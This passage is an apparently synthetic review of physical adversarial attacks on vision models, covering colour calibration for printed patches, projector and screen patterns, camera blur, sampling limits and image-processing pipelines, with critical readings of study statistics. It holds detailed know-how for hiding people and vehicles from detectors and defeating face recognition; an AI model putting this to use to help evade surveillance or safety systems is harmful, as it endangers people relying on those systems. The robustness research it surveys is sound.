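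A stricter approach replaces the penalty with a fixed palette. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) groups the colours of a starting texture into a small palette and allows only mixtures of them. According to the paper, this keeps every colour within the printer's gamut. That holds only if the starting colours were printable, which grouping them on a computer does not show.

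### Measuring the shift or treating it as random

A penalty discourages colours that print badly but does not predict what the printer will produce. To predict that, an attacker can print a chart of known colours, photograph it, and fit a function from each requested colour to the one that came out. Sharif and colleagues used such a function after the optimisation to find, for each colour they wanted, the request whose printed result would come closest. This corrects repeatable shifts but cannot recover a colour outside the printer's gamut.

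Later studies put the map inside the optimisation, so the model receives the predicted printed colours at every step. Requesting an unprintable colour then brings no false benefit, because the map replaces it with one the printer can make. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) fitted a quadratic function to 960 pairs of digital and printed colours, using a phone photograph of a chart printed on a T-shirt. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) printed 729 colours on cloth and used a sixth-degree polynomial. A full quadratic in three variables has ten terms for each output channel, while a sixth-degree polynomial has 84, so it can more easily fit noise in a single photograph. The 2023 study therefore fitted the function to half of the colours and used the other half to choose its degree.

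*TRAP*, the 2026 study of robot-control models, uses a small neural network for the same job, with two layers of 16 units and fewer than 400 adjustable parameters. The software puts the predicted colours into the simulated scene and fits the patch to the perspective of the table. In 15 trials with a real robot arm and an unobstructed patch, the attack altered at least one step of the model's reasoning in 13 and made the robot complete the attacker's task in 5. The study shows the benefit of calibration only in pictures, where the calibrated simulation looks more like the real scene, so the trial results do not measure how much the network contributed.

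Zheng and colleagues did measure how much a similar network contributed, though on only three people. They designed their stickers to lower the similarity that a face-recognition model computed between a new photograph of the wearer and a stored one.

| Person | No sticker | Sticker without colour map | Sticker with colour map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
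| 3 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The map lowered similarity further in all three cases, but only by 0.03 to 0.07. The uncalibrated sticker had already lowered it by 0.57 to 0.70, though some of that drop may come from covering the forehead. For a large, high-contrast sticker, accurate colour seems to help slightly but not to be essential to the attack.

These maps treat each pixel separately, so they cannot represent halftoning or ink spreading into neighbouring pixels. They also include the effects of the camera and lighting, so a map made with one phone indoors may be wrong for another camera in daylight.

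A third remedy is to treat colour error as random and optimise over many sampled shifts. This needs no chart and can cover variation between printers, but it weakens the attack somewhat by making it handle errors that a particular printer never makes. If a printer always dulls orange, for example, there is little point in preparing for a brighter orange. The approaches can be combined, as *TRAP* and Zheng and colleagues both did, by using a map for the repeatable part of the error and random samples for the rest.

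### What happens when the palette is measured

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested whether a smaller set of colours weakens an attack. They used square decals designed to hide vehicles from models that analyse images taken from almost directly overhead. They printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, scanned it, and measured the results.

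The median difference between requested and printed colours was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale on which a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable. The difference exceeded 24.9 for one colour in twenty. Average chroma, the distance of a colour from grey, fell by about 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7.

They then optimised two kinds of decal, one with a palette from the evenly spaced colour cube and the other with colours from the measured chart. Both kinds had the same seventeen recorded settings, including size, starting design and number of steps. Each optimisation used one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, which labels every pixel, and one detector, RetinaNet. The researchers tested the decals on these two models and nine others, using 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles that they had kept out of the optimisation.

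The success rate is the share of vehicles that a model found in the clean image but missed with the decal in place. As a control, the researchers applied the unoptimised starting design at the same size. They ran each optimisation with three random seeds, and the table shows the averages. The last column shows whether all three results for one palette were higher than all three for the other.

| Model | Control | Cube palette | Measured palette | Difference, in points | Results separate? |
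|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | +12.0 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | +2.5 | No |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | +4.1 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | −0.3 | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | +0.5 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% | −12.0 | Yes |
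| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0% | 53.6% | 41.4% | −12.2 | Yes |
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.2 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.7 | Barely |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% | −1.8 | Yes |

The measured palette clearly raised success on three of the first six models, which are all segmentation models with a fixed list of classes. It lowered success on two of the four detectors and on CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its class from a text prompt. With a third prompt, CLIPSeg found no vehicles even in the clean images. The largest gain, on DeepLabv3-R101, needs a caveat because that model found only 27% of the vehicles before any attack. With only three runs per palette, even complete separation between the palettes' results gives a p-value of 0.10.

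The comparison took place in simulation. It shows how restricting the palette affects what the optimisation can find, but not how the cube-palette decal would perform after a real printer altered its colours. Those colours were typically 8.0 CIEDE2000 units from the nearest colour the printer could make.

### Which colours matter

The gains may arise because a duller, smaller palette forces the optimisation towards simpler patterns, which survive better when seen from high up. Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more decals, including one from a new run with the measured eight-colour palette.

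| What varied | Palettes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average chroma, always eight colours | 16, 33 (measured), 48, 59 | 10.3%, 15.1%, 14.6%, 14.2% |
| Number of colours, chroma about 33 | 3, 5, 8 (measured), 16, 32 | 11.0%, 11.9%, 15.1%, 10.7%, 12.6% |
| Hues chosen at random, always eight colours | Three random sets | 3.5%, 11.3%, 13.6% |

Results had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points across seeds. Raising chroma above the measured level made no clear difference, though a very grey palette did worse. Results showed no trend with the number of colours. The random palettes had the same number of colours and nearly the same lightness and chroma as the measured one, yet their results varied most. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the particular hues matter more than how many there are or how vivid they are, but do not settle why.

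The evidence that hue matters is weaker than the spread suggests, because each palette had only one run and most of the spread comes from the palette that scored 3.5%. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also found that colours matter. It swapped the palettes of finished patterns for others without optimising again, and the patterns lost their adversarial effect, performing about as well as the study's reference patterns. A complete swap changes colours much more than most printers do, but the result shows that the shapes alone did not produce the effect.

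### What the controls account for

On the detectors, the unoptimised decal produced between a third and nearly nine-tenths of the optimised decal's raw success rate. Averaged over the three runs, the optimised decal's rate was at most about 2.5 percentage points above this control on any detector. Reporting only the 5.6% for FCOS would credit the optimised pattern with an effect that comes mostly from putting any decal on the roof.

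The measured effect of optimisation also depends on the control. In one run, SegFormer-B0 missed 12.7% of vehicles with the optimised measured-palette decal, 0.1% with the unoptimised design and 8.2% with a plain grey square of the same size. The optimised decal's advantage is therefore 12.6 points over the unoptimised design, but only 4.5 over the grey square. This does not affect the comparison between palettes, since both have the same control.

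### The printed test

Shrestha and colleagues printed the measured-palette decal at a small scale, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each with and without it. They scaled the camera distance to match the simulated altitudes. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

With zero successes in 21 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. This is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which 21 straight failures would have a 5% chance of occurring (1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133). The 12.1% that the researchers report for simulation falls below this bound, but they do not name the model behind it, and RetinaNet's average in simulation was only about 5%. At that rate, 21 straight failures would occur about a third of the time, so the test could easily have missed an effect of the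 size that simulation predicted for this detector.

Even the 13.3% bound may be too low. It assumes 21 independent attempts, but the photographs came from only seven camera poses. If all the pairs from a pose succeed or fail together, there are effectively seven attempts, and the bound rises to about 35%. The decal succeeded once, in a photograph that the researchers excluded because it was taken from closer than the simulated range. They estimate that a clear answer would require about a hundred usable pairs.

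They printed only the measured-palette decal, so the test cannot show whether measuring the gamut helps in practice. They could not test segmentation either, because the segmentation model outlined the toy vehicles well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs. The printed test therefore included none of the models on which the measured palette had raised the success rate.

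## What changes when the perturbation is projected or shown on a screen?

A printed decal replaces the colours of the surface it covers, whereas a projector adds light to the surface, so the result depends on the object's colour and on how bright the ambient light is. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* that a projector can brighten a surface but cannot darken it.

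### Which changes a projector can make

A simple model of one colour channel at one pixel is

camera value = g(reflectance × (ambient + projected)).

Reflectance is the share of light that the surface reflects, from 0 to 1. Ambient and projected are the amounts of light reaching the surface from each source, in lux. The camera's response function, g, turns the reflected light into a number from 0 to 255 and clips anything brighter. Printing changes the reflectance, while projection changes only the last term.

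In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected patterns onto a stop sign, and their measurements give realistic light levels. From two metres away, their office projector put about 800 lux of white light on the sign. Their dimmest room had 120 lux of ambient light, and they gave a figure of about 18,000 lux for a sunny day. Suppose a light surface reflects 80% of the light and a dark one 10%, and the camera's exposure gives a perfectly white surface a pixel value of 255 under the full beam. Let g raise the light, as a fraction of the level that gives 255, to the power 1/2.2, which is close to the usual curve for image files.

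| Surface | Ambient light | Projector off | Projector at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Indoors, 120 lux | 91 | 230 |
| Dark | Indoors, 120 lux | 35 | 90 |
| Light | Sunny day, 18,000 lux | 226 | 230 |
| Dark | Sunny day, 18,000 lux | 88 | 90 |

Indoors, the attacker can set the light pixel anywhere from 91 to 230. The attacker can't produce a pattern that needs a value of 40 there, because the projector can't remove the room light. The dark pixel can't rise above 90, because the surface absorbs nine-tenths of the beam. In sunshine, the projector changes the light pixel by about 4 levels and the dark one by about 2, much less than the 16 levels that Kurakin and colleagues allowed for their faint digital perturbations.

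The same limits apply separately to red, green and blue. A red sign reflects little blue light, so a blue beam barely changes it. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a sticker can be black or white, but most projections onto a stop sign come out reddish. A projector can therefore produce a narrower range of colours on the sign than a printer can, and that range differs between the sign's red and white parts.

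Printed patterns also keep their contrast better than projected ones in daylight. Two inks that reflect 80% and 10% of the light keep their ratio of eight to one however bright the day is, because each reflects light in proportion to the ambient light. A projector, however, lets the attacker change the pattern or switch it off without touching the object.

### Fitting the response from samples

Attackers rarely know the reflectance, the projector's output and the camera's response separately, so they measure the combined effect. Lovisotto and colleagues projected 27 plain colours, made from three levels each of red, green and blue, and filmed the sign under each one. They took the median of ten frames to suppress sensor noise, and left a gap between colours because the camera needed a few frames to settle. Each sample consisted of a surface colour, a projected colour and the colour the camera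 recorded.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the other two, with an error below 1% per channel, so that the optimisation could pass gradients through it to the projected pattern. Like the colour maps for printers, the network does not model blur, so they also limited the pattern to a grid of 25 by 25 cells and penalised total variation. They fitted the network with a webcam and tested the attack with a phone, which suggests that the network does not need to match the camera exactly for such coarse patterns.

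The table shows how often each model missed the sign when the researchers had optimised the projection against that model.

| Model | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (detector) | 100.0% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN (detector) | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| Gtsrb-CNN (classifier) | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| Lisa-CNN (classifier) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.5% |

Even at 600 lux, the projector put more light on the sign than the room did. But in the simple model, the lowest value for the light pixel rises from 91 to 157, which leaves about half the original range. Lovisotto and colleagues also drove a car towards the sign shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux. The projection fooled both classifiers throughout the approach and both detectors more than 77% of the time. They conclude that the attack is feasible at dusk or under dark cloud but not in bright daylight.

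Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, used an explicit equation instead of a network. For each pixel,

recorded colour = V·M(u) + b,

where u is the colour sent to the projector. M is the projector's brightness curve, V is a 3-by-3 matrix that describes how the surface and camera mix the three colour channels, and b is the reflected ambient light. V takes the place of reflectance in the simple model, and b that of reflectance times ambient light. The equation has no separate camera curve. Six photographs are enough to fit it: five of plain colours and one of a pattern that runs through all 256 brightness levels.

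The equation also works in reverse. After each step of the attack, the researchers converted the desired colours into projector inputs, clipped any that the projector could not produce, and converted the result back, which kept the optimisation to reachable colours. They also started from uniform grey light, so that a pattern could dim some areas as well as brighten others. With 400 lux of grey light, the light pixel in the indoor example starts at 178, and the attacker can lower it only to 91.

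Gnanasambandam and colleagues ran 64 targeted attacks on real objects, and 31 succeeded. All 16 attacks on a cardigan worked, compared with 8 of 16 on a basketball, 4 of 16 on a mug and 3 of 16 on a teddy bear. They attribute the differences mainly to optics, since shiny or strongly coloured surfaces limit the colours an attack can produce. The choice of classifier mattered much less.

They tested the value of calibration by trying to make a classifier assign a book to each of 15 wrong classes. The attack succeeded for 10 classes with their equation, and for 3 of those 10 with an earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole scene. The test used only one object, but the gain looks larger than the one Zheng and colleagues got from a colour map for printed stickers. A likely reason is that a sticker has the same paper everywhere, while the right correction for a projection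 varies with the object's colours.

More recent models also represent the object's shape. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) reconstructs the scene from photographs taken at 18 viewpoints. Its final step adds the reflected projector light to the ambient light, applies the camera's curve and clips the result, much as the simple model does. In tests on five scenes from new viewpoints, faint projections produced a wrong answer 74.9% of the time and the attacker's chosen class 32.0% of the time. The 74.9% includes views that a classifier would have got wrong without the projection. Dark surfaces returned too little light for an accurate reconstruction, and even a slight movement of the object could misalign the pattern.

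### A display in front of the lens

*EvilEye*, the attack in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, adds the pattern at the camera instead of on the object. A half-reflecting sheet of glass reflects light from a small display into the lens and lets light from the scene through. The model becomes g(reflectance × ambient + display), so the object's colour no longer limits the added light. The display still cannot subtract light, and it is so close to the lens that it appears out of focus.

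To capture this blur, the researchers needed a mapping that used the whole pattern, not just one colour at a time. They displayed 10,000 patterns of randomly placed coloured dots, photographed each with the display on and off, and subtracted one photograph from the other. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that turns one image into another, to predict the subtracted image from the pattern. Its mean squared error was about one forty-fifth that of a similarly sized network of the type used in *SLAP*.

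Indoors, *EvilEye* fooled a traffic-sign classifier in every frame up to 600 lux and in 88.7% of frames at 3,000 lux. It worked less well against detectors as the light increased. For direct sunlight, the researchers added a dark filter that blocked about 90% of the light from the scene but none from the display, and they report more than 80% success at 60,000 lux. The filter may have contributed by making the signs harder to see. *SLAP* reached that success rate against two of its four models at 300 lux, although the *EvilEye* researchers write that earlier attacks did so only below 120 lux.

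Unlike a printed sticker, which affects only one sign, the display can affect every sign the camera sees and show a different pattern for each. But someone has to attach it to the camera, and the fitted mapping works only for that camera.

### Optimising on the real equipment

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, give two reasons for fitting a model. Nobody can compute gradients through a physical projector and camera, and searching without gradients on real equipment is very slow. PAPLA, the method from Biton and colleagues described earlier, nevertheless optimises on the real equipment without a model.

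Across five objects and two detectors, digitally learned patches lowered average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 on the computer, but only to 0.90 once printed. A second experiment compared printed patches with patches learned through the projector, averaging ten runs for each object. YOLOv3's confidence in four objects was between 0.96 and 1.00 with the printed patches and between 0 and 0.04 with the projected ones. With a different attack on Faster R-CNN, confidence in a model car was 0.12 with projection and 0.99 in print. Confidence in a potted plant was 0.46 with projection and 0.90 in print.

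The patches in this comparison differ in both their medium and how they were learned. The projected patches also altered the recorded image about four times as much, measured by L2 distance, partly because light spilled beyond the patch. Some of their advantage may therefore come from brightness. Showing the digitally learned patches through the same projector would separate the effect of the medium from that of the learning method.

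Kusakabe and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a one-twelfth scale model of a room. They attacked a model that estimates depth from a single picture, using one pattern optimised in simulation and another optimised with a real projector and camera. The first pattern made the right half of a locker disappear from the depth map in simulation, but had much less effect when projected in the room. The second worked about as well in the room as the first had in simulation. They tested only one locker, but both patterns used light, so this is better evidence that optimising on the real equipment helps. Optimising this way is also slow. An attack on a newer model, Depth Anything v2, used 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or 54,400 projections and photographs.

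Biton and colleagues also varied the conditions in 81 runs against a miniature car. The table gives the median fall in YOLOv3's confidence.

| Condition | Settings | Median fall in confidence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector output | 1,800, 3,000, 6,000 lumens | 6.7%, 9.2%, 29.6% | 0.09 |
| Ambient light | 100, 200, 400 lux | 12.7%, 10.6%, 8.9% | 0.33 |
| Camera distance | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 m | 0.7%, 15.9%, 76.5% | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
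| Camera angle | −20°, 0°, 20° | 10.5%, 45.5%, 6.3% | 0.11 |

Distance had by far the clearest effect, but the patch may not be fully responsible for it. Beyond 1.5 m, YOLOv3 could not detect the little car even without a patch, so at 1.5 m a small disturbance may have been enough to hide it. The weak result for ambient light does not contradict *SLAP*, because the medians fall as the room gets brighter and the experiment stopped at 400 lux.

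Surface colour affected the attack as the simple model predicts. On otherwise identical cups, projected patches reduced Faster R-CNN's confidence to zero when the cup was white, light grey or yellow. The reduction was 78% on green, 46% on orange and 45% on blue. Outdoors, PAPLA hid a parked car from YOLOv4 but only lowered the detector's confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. Biton and colleagues accept that print is better for moving targets and for objects such as bicycles.

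### Patterns shown on a screen

A screen produces its own light and covers whatever is behind it, so it can look darker than its surroundings as well as brighter, which a projected patch cannot do on a dark object. Daylight still weakens it. A screen with a brightness of 500 candelas per square metre is about sixteen times as bright as white paper in a 120-lux room, but only about a ninth as bright as the same paper in 18,000-lux sunshine. Reflections on the glass also lighten its blacks.

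Unlike a print, a screen can show a different pattern for each viewpoint. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes a car fitted with flat screens, which switched patches according to the camera's position. The patches misled YOLOv2 in up to 90% of video frames. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, the screen was mounted on another moving vehicle, and a trained neural network simulated how the displayed patch would look to the camera.

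Researchers also use screens for convenience. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tests patches on a flat screen to make the comparison repeatable and fair, although the patches could be printed on a T-shirt. This test leaves out printing errors, so it doesn't measure how well the patches would work on cloth.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) used patches displayed on a phone held near the mouth to stop a commercial camera from recognising an enrolled user. They argue that a display "removes the need for total-variation regularization", because smoothness matters less when the patch isn't printed. But smoothed patches succeeded in 56% of trials and unsmoothed ones in 48%, with 125 trials of each method (five volunteers each tried five patches five times). Smoothing also gave slightly better results on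 both of the other face-recognition systems they tested.

With only five people, a gap of eight points could be chance, so the trials do not show that smoothing helps. They suggest instead that the attack can work without smoothing, since three existing methods, also displayed on the phone, succeeded in only 24% to 28% of trials. A screen removes the printer's errors, but the camera can still blur fine detail, which is why Lovisotto and colleagues kept the total-variation penalty even though they printed nothing. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test printed versions of their patches, so their results cannot show whether a phone works better than paper.

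## What does the camera change before the model sees the image?

Printed, projected and on-screen attacks all reach the target model through a camera. The image changes in the air and the lens, on the sensor, and in software.

### Distance, angle and blur

An object L metres wide, facing a camera d metres away, spans fL/d pixels in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a sign 0.75 m wide spans 75 pixels at 10 m and 25 pixels at 30 m. If the attacker's design for the sign is 300 pixels wide, each image pixel covers a 4 × 4 block of design pixels at 10 m and a 12 × 12 block at 30 m, so the camera averages 16 design pixels into one at 10 m and 144 into one at 30 m.

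Turning the sign away from the camera narrows it by the cosine of the angle, so at 60° it is half as many pixels wide. Moving the camera can also remove parts of a pattern from the image. In the projector experiments by Li and colleagues, a teddy bear hid some of the pattern on the background when the camera moved, and in another scene some of the pattern fell outside the frame.

The lens spreads the light from each point over a small spot, which grows when the image is out of focus. Large shapes keep their contrast, while stripes narrower than the spot fade into a uniform tone.

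Movement during the exposure smears the image further. Suppose the camera is on a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the sign stands 3 m to one side of the car's path, and the shutter is open for a hundredth of a second. The car moves 15 cm in that time, which shifts the sign in the image by about 4.5 pixels at a distance of 10 m but only half a pixel at 30 m. The closer view records finer detail but also blurs more.

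### The sampling limit

Averaging especially weakens faint, fine-grained perturbations. If an attacker randomly makes each design pixel on the 300-pixel sign 16 levels lighter or darker, averaging leaves a typical change of about 4 levels at 10 m and 1.3 levels at 30 m. A solid block 30 design pixels wide survives averaging much better because its pixels all change in the same direction, and it still spans 7.5 image pixels at 10 m and 2.5 at 30 m.

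To record a repeating pattern, a camera needs at least two image pixels for each repeat. On this sign, the repeats must be at least 2 cm apart at 10 m and 6 cm apart at 30 m. Anything finer either averages out to a flat tone or produces a false, coarser pattern (aliasing). Lu and colleagues meant this limit when they attributed the failure of their iterative stop signs at 1.5 m to resolution.

Shrestha and colleagues, who measured a printer's gamut for their aerial decals, express the same relation as

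ρ = Rg/s.

R is the number of texels (design pixels) along one side of the pattern, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. ρ is the number of texels per image pixel. For the sign at 10 m, g is 1 cm, and 300 × 0.01 / 0.75 gives 4 again. Their decal had 256 texels across 2 m, and they designed it for pixels covering 5.6 cm, which gives 7.17. They blurred the decal to match during optimisation, so that it could not depend on detail the camera would lose.

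The table shows how often SegFormer-B0 missed a vehicle in simulated views from almost directly overhead. The widths follow from the simulated camera's focal length of 711 pixels.

| Altitude | Width of the decal in the image | Texels per pixel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 pixels | 3.4–5.4 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 pixels | 5.4–7.2 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 pixels | 7.2–9.0 | 6.7% |
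| 50–63 m | 28–23 pixels | 9.0–11.3 | 3.6% |

The unoptimised decal had almost no effect at any altitude, so the decline is specific to the optimised pattern. Lost detail probably explains only part of the decline. A pixel covers 5.6 cm at an altitude of about 40 m, so the blur should already have removed most of the detail that a camera at 30 to 40 m could not record, yet success in that band was only 18.2%. Each band contains only 55 to 68 views, all of the same three vehicles.

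Across all altitudes, the attack's success rate fell from 28.9% within 10° of vertical to zero beyond 60°. At a fixed altitude, a camera at 60° is twice as far from the decal as one directly above it and views it at a slant, so the decal appears half as wide and a quarter as tall in the image.

Distance may also help the attacker by making detection itself harder, as in the projector tests by Biton and colleagues. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure, filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 m away. In good light, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly stayed below a confidence of 0.5. Faster R-CNN and a transformer-based detector were more reliable at close range but got worse farther away. The study attributes this decline to a distant person producing fewer pixels and a weaker signal.

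Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, give two reasons why patterns worn by pedestrians often fail at medium and long distances. Simulated distant patterns look different from real ones, so the optimisation relies on inaccurate images, and changes that help at one distance may hurt at another. They address the first problem by simulating haze, the camera, and its sharpening and contrast adjustments. For the second, they optimise the overall pattern for long distances and its textures for short ones.

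### Total variation

An attacker who does not know the distance can still favour coarse patterns by penalising total variation, the measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. Leonenkova and colleagues write it as

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²),

where pᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the patch in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all its pixels.

An 8 by 8 pixel patch with a left half of value 100 and a right half of value 132 has a total variation of 256, because only the boundary contributes. A checkerboard of single pixels with the same two values has a total variation of about 2,665. With the sign at 10 m, the camera would average each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one. If the blocks line up with the boundary, the two halves stay at 100 and 132, while the checkerboard becomes a uniform 116.

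Smooth patterns survive blur and noise reduction because mixing neighbouring pixels changes little when their values are already similar. *SwitchPatch* (2025), a study of patches whose effect changes with their surroundings, uses a smoothness penalty to avoid overfitting to digital images.

Total variation is only a rough substitute for the sampling limit, since it does not account for distance or focal length. It also penalises bold edges that almost any camera would record. Shrestha and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty at the edges of their starting design, which smoothed the areas between them without erasing the design. A heavier penalty also gives the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, because the patch must be smoother. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, a weight of 2.5 gave a good compromise between a natural-looking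 patch and a strong attack.

### From sensor readings to a finished picture

A typical colour sensor measures only one colour at each pixel. In the common Bayer layout, half the pixels have green filters, a quarter have red and a quarter have blue. Software estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Red measurements are two pixels apart in each direction, and so are blue ones, so the camera records fine colour patterns less accurately than fine patterns of light and dark.

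Noise enters at the sensor as well. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies randomly. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the standard deviation is √N. For 10,000 photons that is 100, or 1% of the average, and for 100 photons it is 10, or 10%. The electronics that read the sensor add more noise. A pattern that changes the light by 5% therefore stands out from the noise at a well-lit pixel but not at a dark one.

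The image signal processor, or ISP, then turns the raw readings into a picture. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) models the main steps as

finished image = Γ(M · (D(raw) ⊙ g)).

D is demosaicing, which also spreads each pixel's random error to its neighbours. Next, g multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate white-balance gains. M is a 3-by-3 matrix that converts the camera's colours to standard ones, and Γ is a curve that brightens the darker tones.

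A longer exposure multiplies all the sensor's readings by about the same factor. This preserves a pattern unless its brightest parts reach the sensor's maximum, where they all get the same value. White balance is harder for an attacker to predict. The camera usually estimates the colour of the light from the scene, so the same patch may come out in slightly different colours beside a red wall and beside a green hedge.

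Commercial ISPs do more than this equation includes. *RAW-Adapter* (2025), a study of models that work from raw readings, lists noise reduction and corrections for black level and lens shading among the basic steps. It adds that many other ISP operations are meant more to improve how a picture looks than to help machine vision. Noise reduction smooths away faint, irregular detail, which is what many digital perturbations consist of. Sharpening instead increases the contrast of edges.

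A camera's image signal processor (ISP) can strengthen a perturbation as well as weaken it. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) photographed a monitor displaying pictures with perturbations of up to 16 out of 255. After the ISP processed the photographs, some perturbations were larger than 16.

Compression removes more fine detail and commonly stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Finally, software crops and resizes the picture to fit the model, which repeats the sampling problem. Shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 reduces the sign at 10 m from 75 pixels to 25, as if it were 30 m away. An attacker who knows the camera but not the resizing may therefore design the attack for the wrong distance. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2026) addresses this uncertainty by training a perturbation generator on varying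 amounts of scaling and compression. After such processing, its perturbations fooled robust models on ImageNet pictures 96.3% of the time on average.

### The same pattern through different cameras

Cameras differ at nearly every one of these steps, including noise, so a pattern that works despite one camera's noise may fail with another's. When Biton and colleagues repeatedly photographed an unchanging scene, about 90% of the pixels changed between photographs from a stereo camera and about 72% between photographs from a dashboard camera. But the largest changes were bigger with the dashboard camera, at 88 to 125 out of 255, compared with 45 to 87 for the stereo camera.

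Phan and colleagues exploited differences between ISPs. They photographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and passed the raw readings through two commercial chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, and two simple software pipelines. The same classifier then classified all the resulting images. The chips are proprietary and provide no gradients, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each one, then trained it further on the pictures under attack and perturbed versions of them. The optimisation alternated between steps that moved the classifier towards a chosen wrong class when the image passed through one ISP and steps that preserved its original answer when the image passed through the others.

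When the attacks targeted the Movidius chip, 92.2% produced the chosen class. The same perturbations changed the classifier's prediction in 4.3% of cases with the ARM chip and in none with the software pipelines. Without the steps that protected these other image signal processors, their rates were between 28% and 40%.

However, Phan and colleagues added these perturbations to the raw readings after taking the photographs, so the perturbations never passed through a lens. A real attacker could alter the raw readings only from inside the camera system. In a second experiment, they displayed the perturbed pictures on the monitor, used the ARM chip throughout, and computed each perturbation for one of two lenses. Perturbations computed for the first lens succeeded 90.7% of the time through that lens, but changed the answer only 4.5% of the time through the second. For perturbations computed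 for the second lens, the figures were 91.5% through that lens and 5.2% through the first.

This experiment allowed changes of up to 20 out of 255, instead of the usual 8, to make up for what the display and camera would remove. The perturbations seemed to exploit the levels of detail that each lens transmits well. The test shows that optics can decide whether a pattern works, but because the camera stood on a tripod in front of the monitor, it doesn't show whether the pattern would work from another position.

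Attackers more often want a pattern that works through any camera. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed such a pattern, a patch called CAP that hides people from the YOLOv5 detector. They used 2,270 pairs of images to train a neural network that imitates a camera's image signal processor (ISP), with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. The optimisation alternates between 20 steps that improve the patch and 20 steps that adjust the settings to defeat it, so the patch has to work under the ISP settings that harm it most.

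They then photographed a person carrying each patch with six cameras: a Sony α7R4, a Canon DS126231, an iPhone 15, a Redmi K20, a Huawei P50 and a Samsung S22. Each single-camera figure in the table comes from 20 photographs taken over four sessions. AdvPatch and T-SEA are earlier attacks.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
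| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| CAP without simulated ISP | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| CAP with random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
| Full CAP | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

AdvPatch worked in 7 of the 20 photographs from the Canon and in none from the iPhone, so a test with a single camera could have been misleading. CAP beat AdvPatch on every camera, but most of that advantage did not come from simulating an ISP, since CAP averaged 70.0% without one. Simulating random ISP settings did not raise this average. It rose to 95.8% only when the optimisation searched for settings that would defeat the patch.

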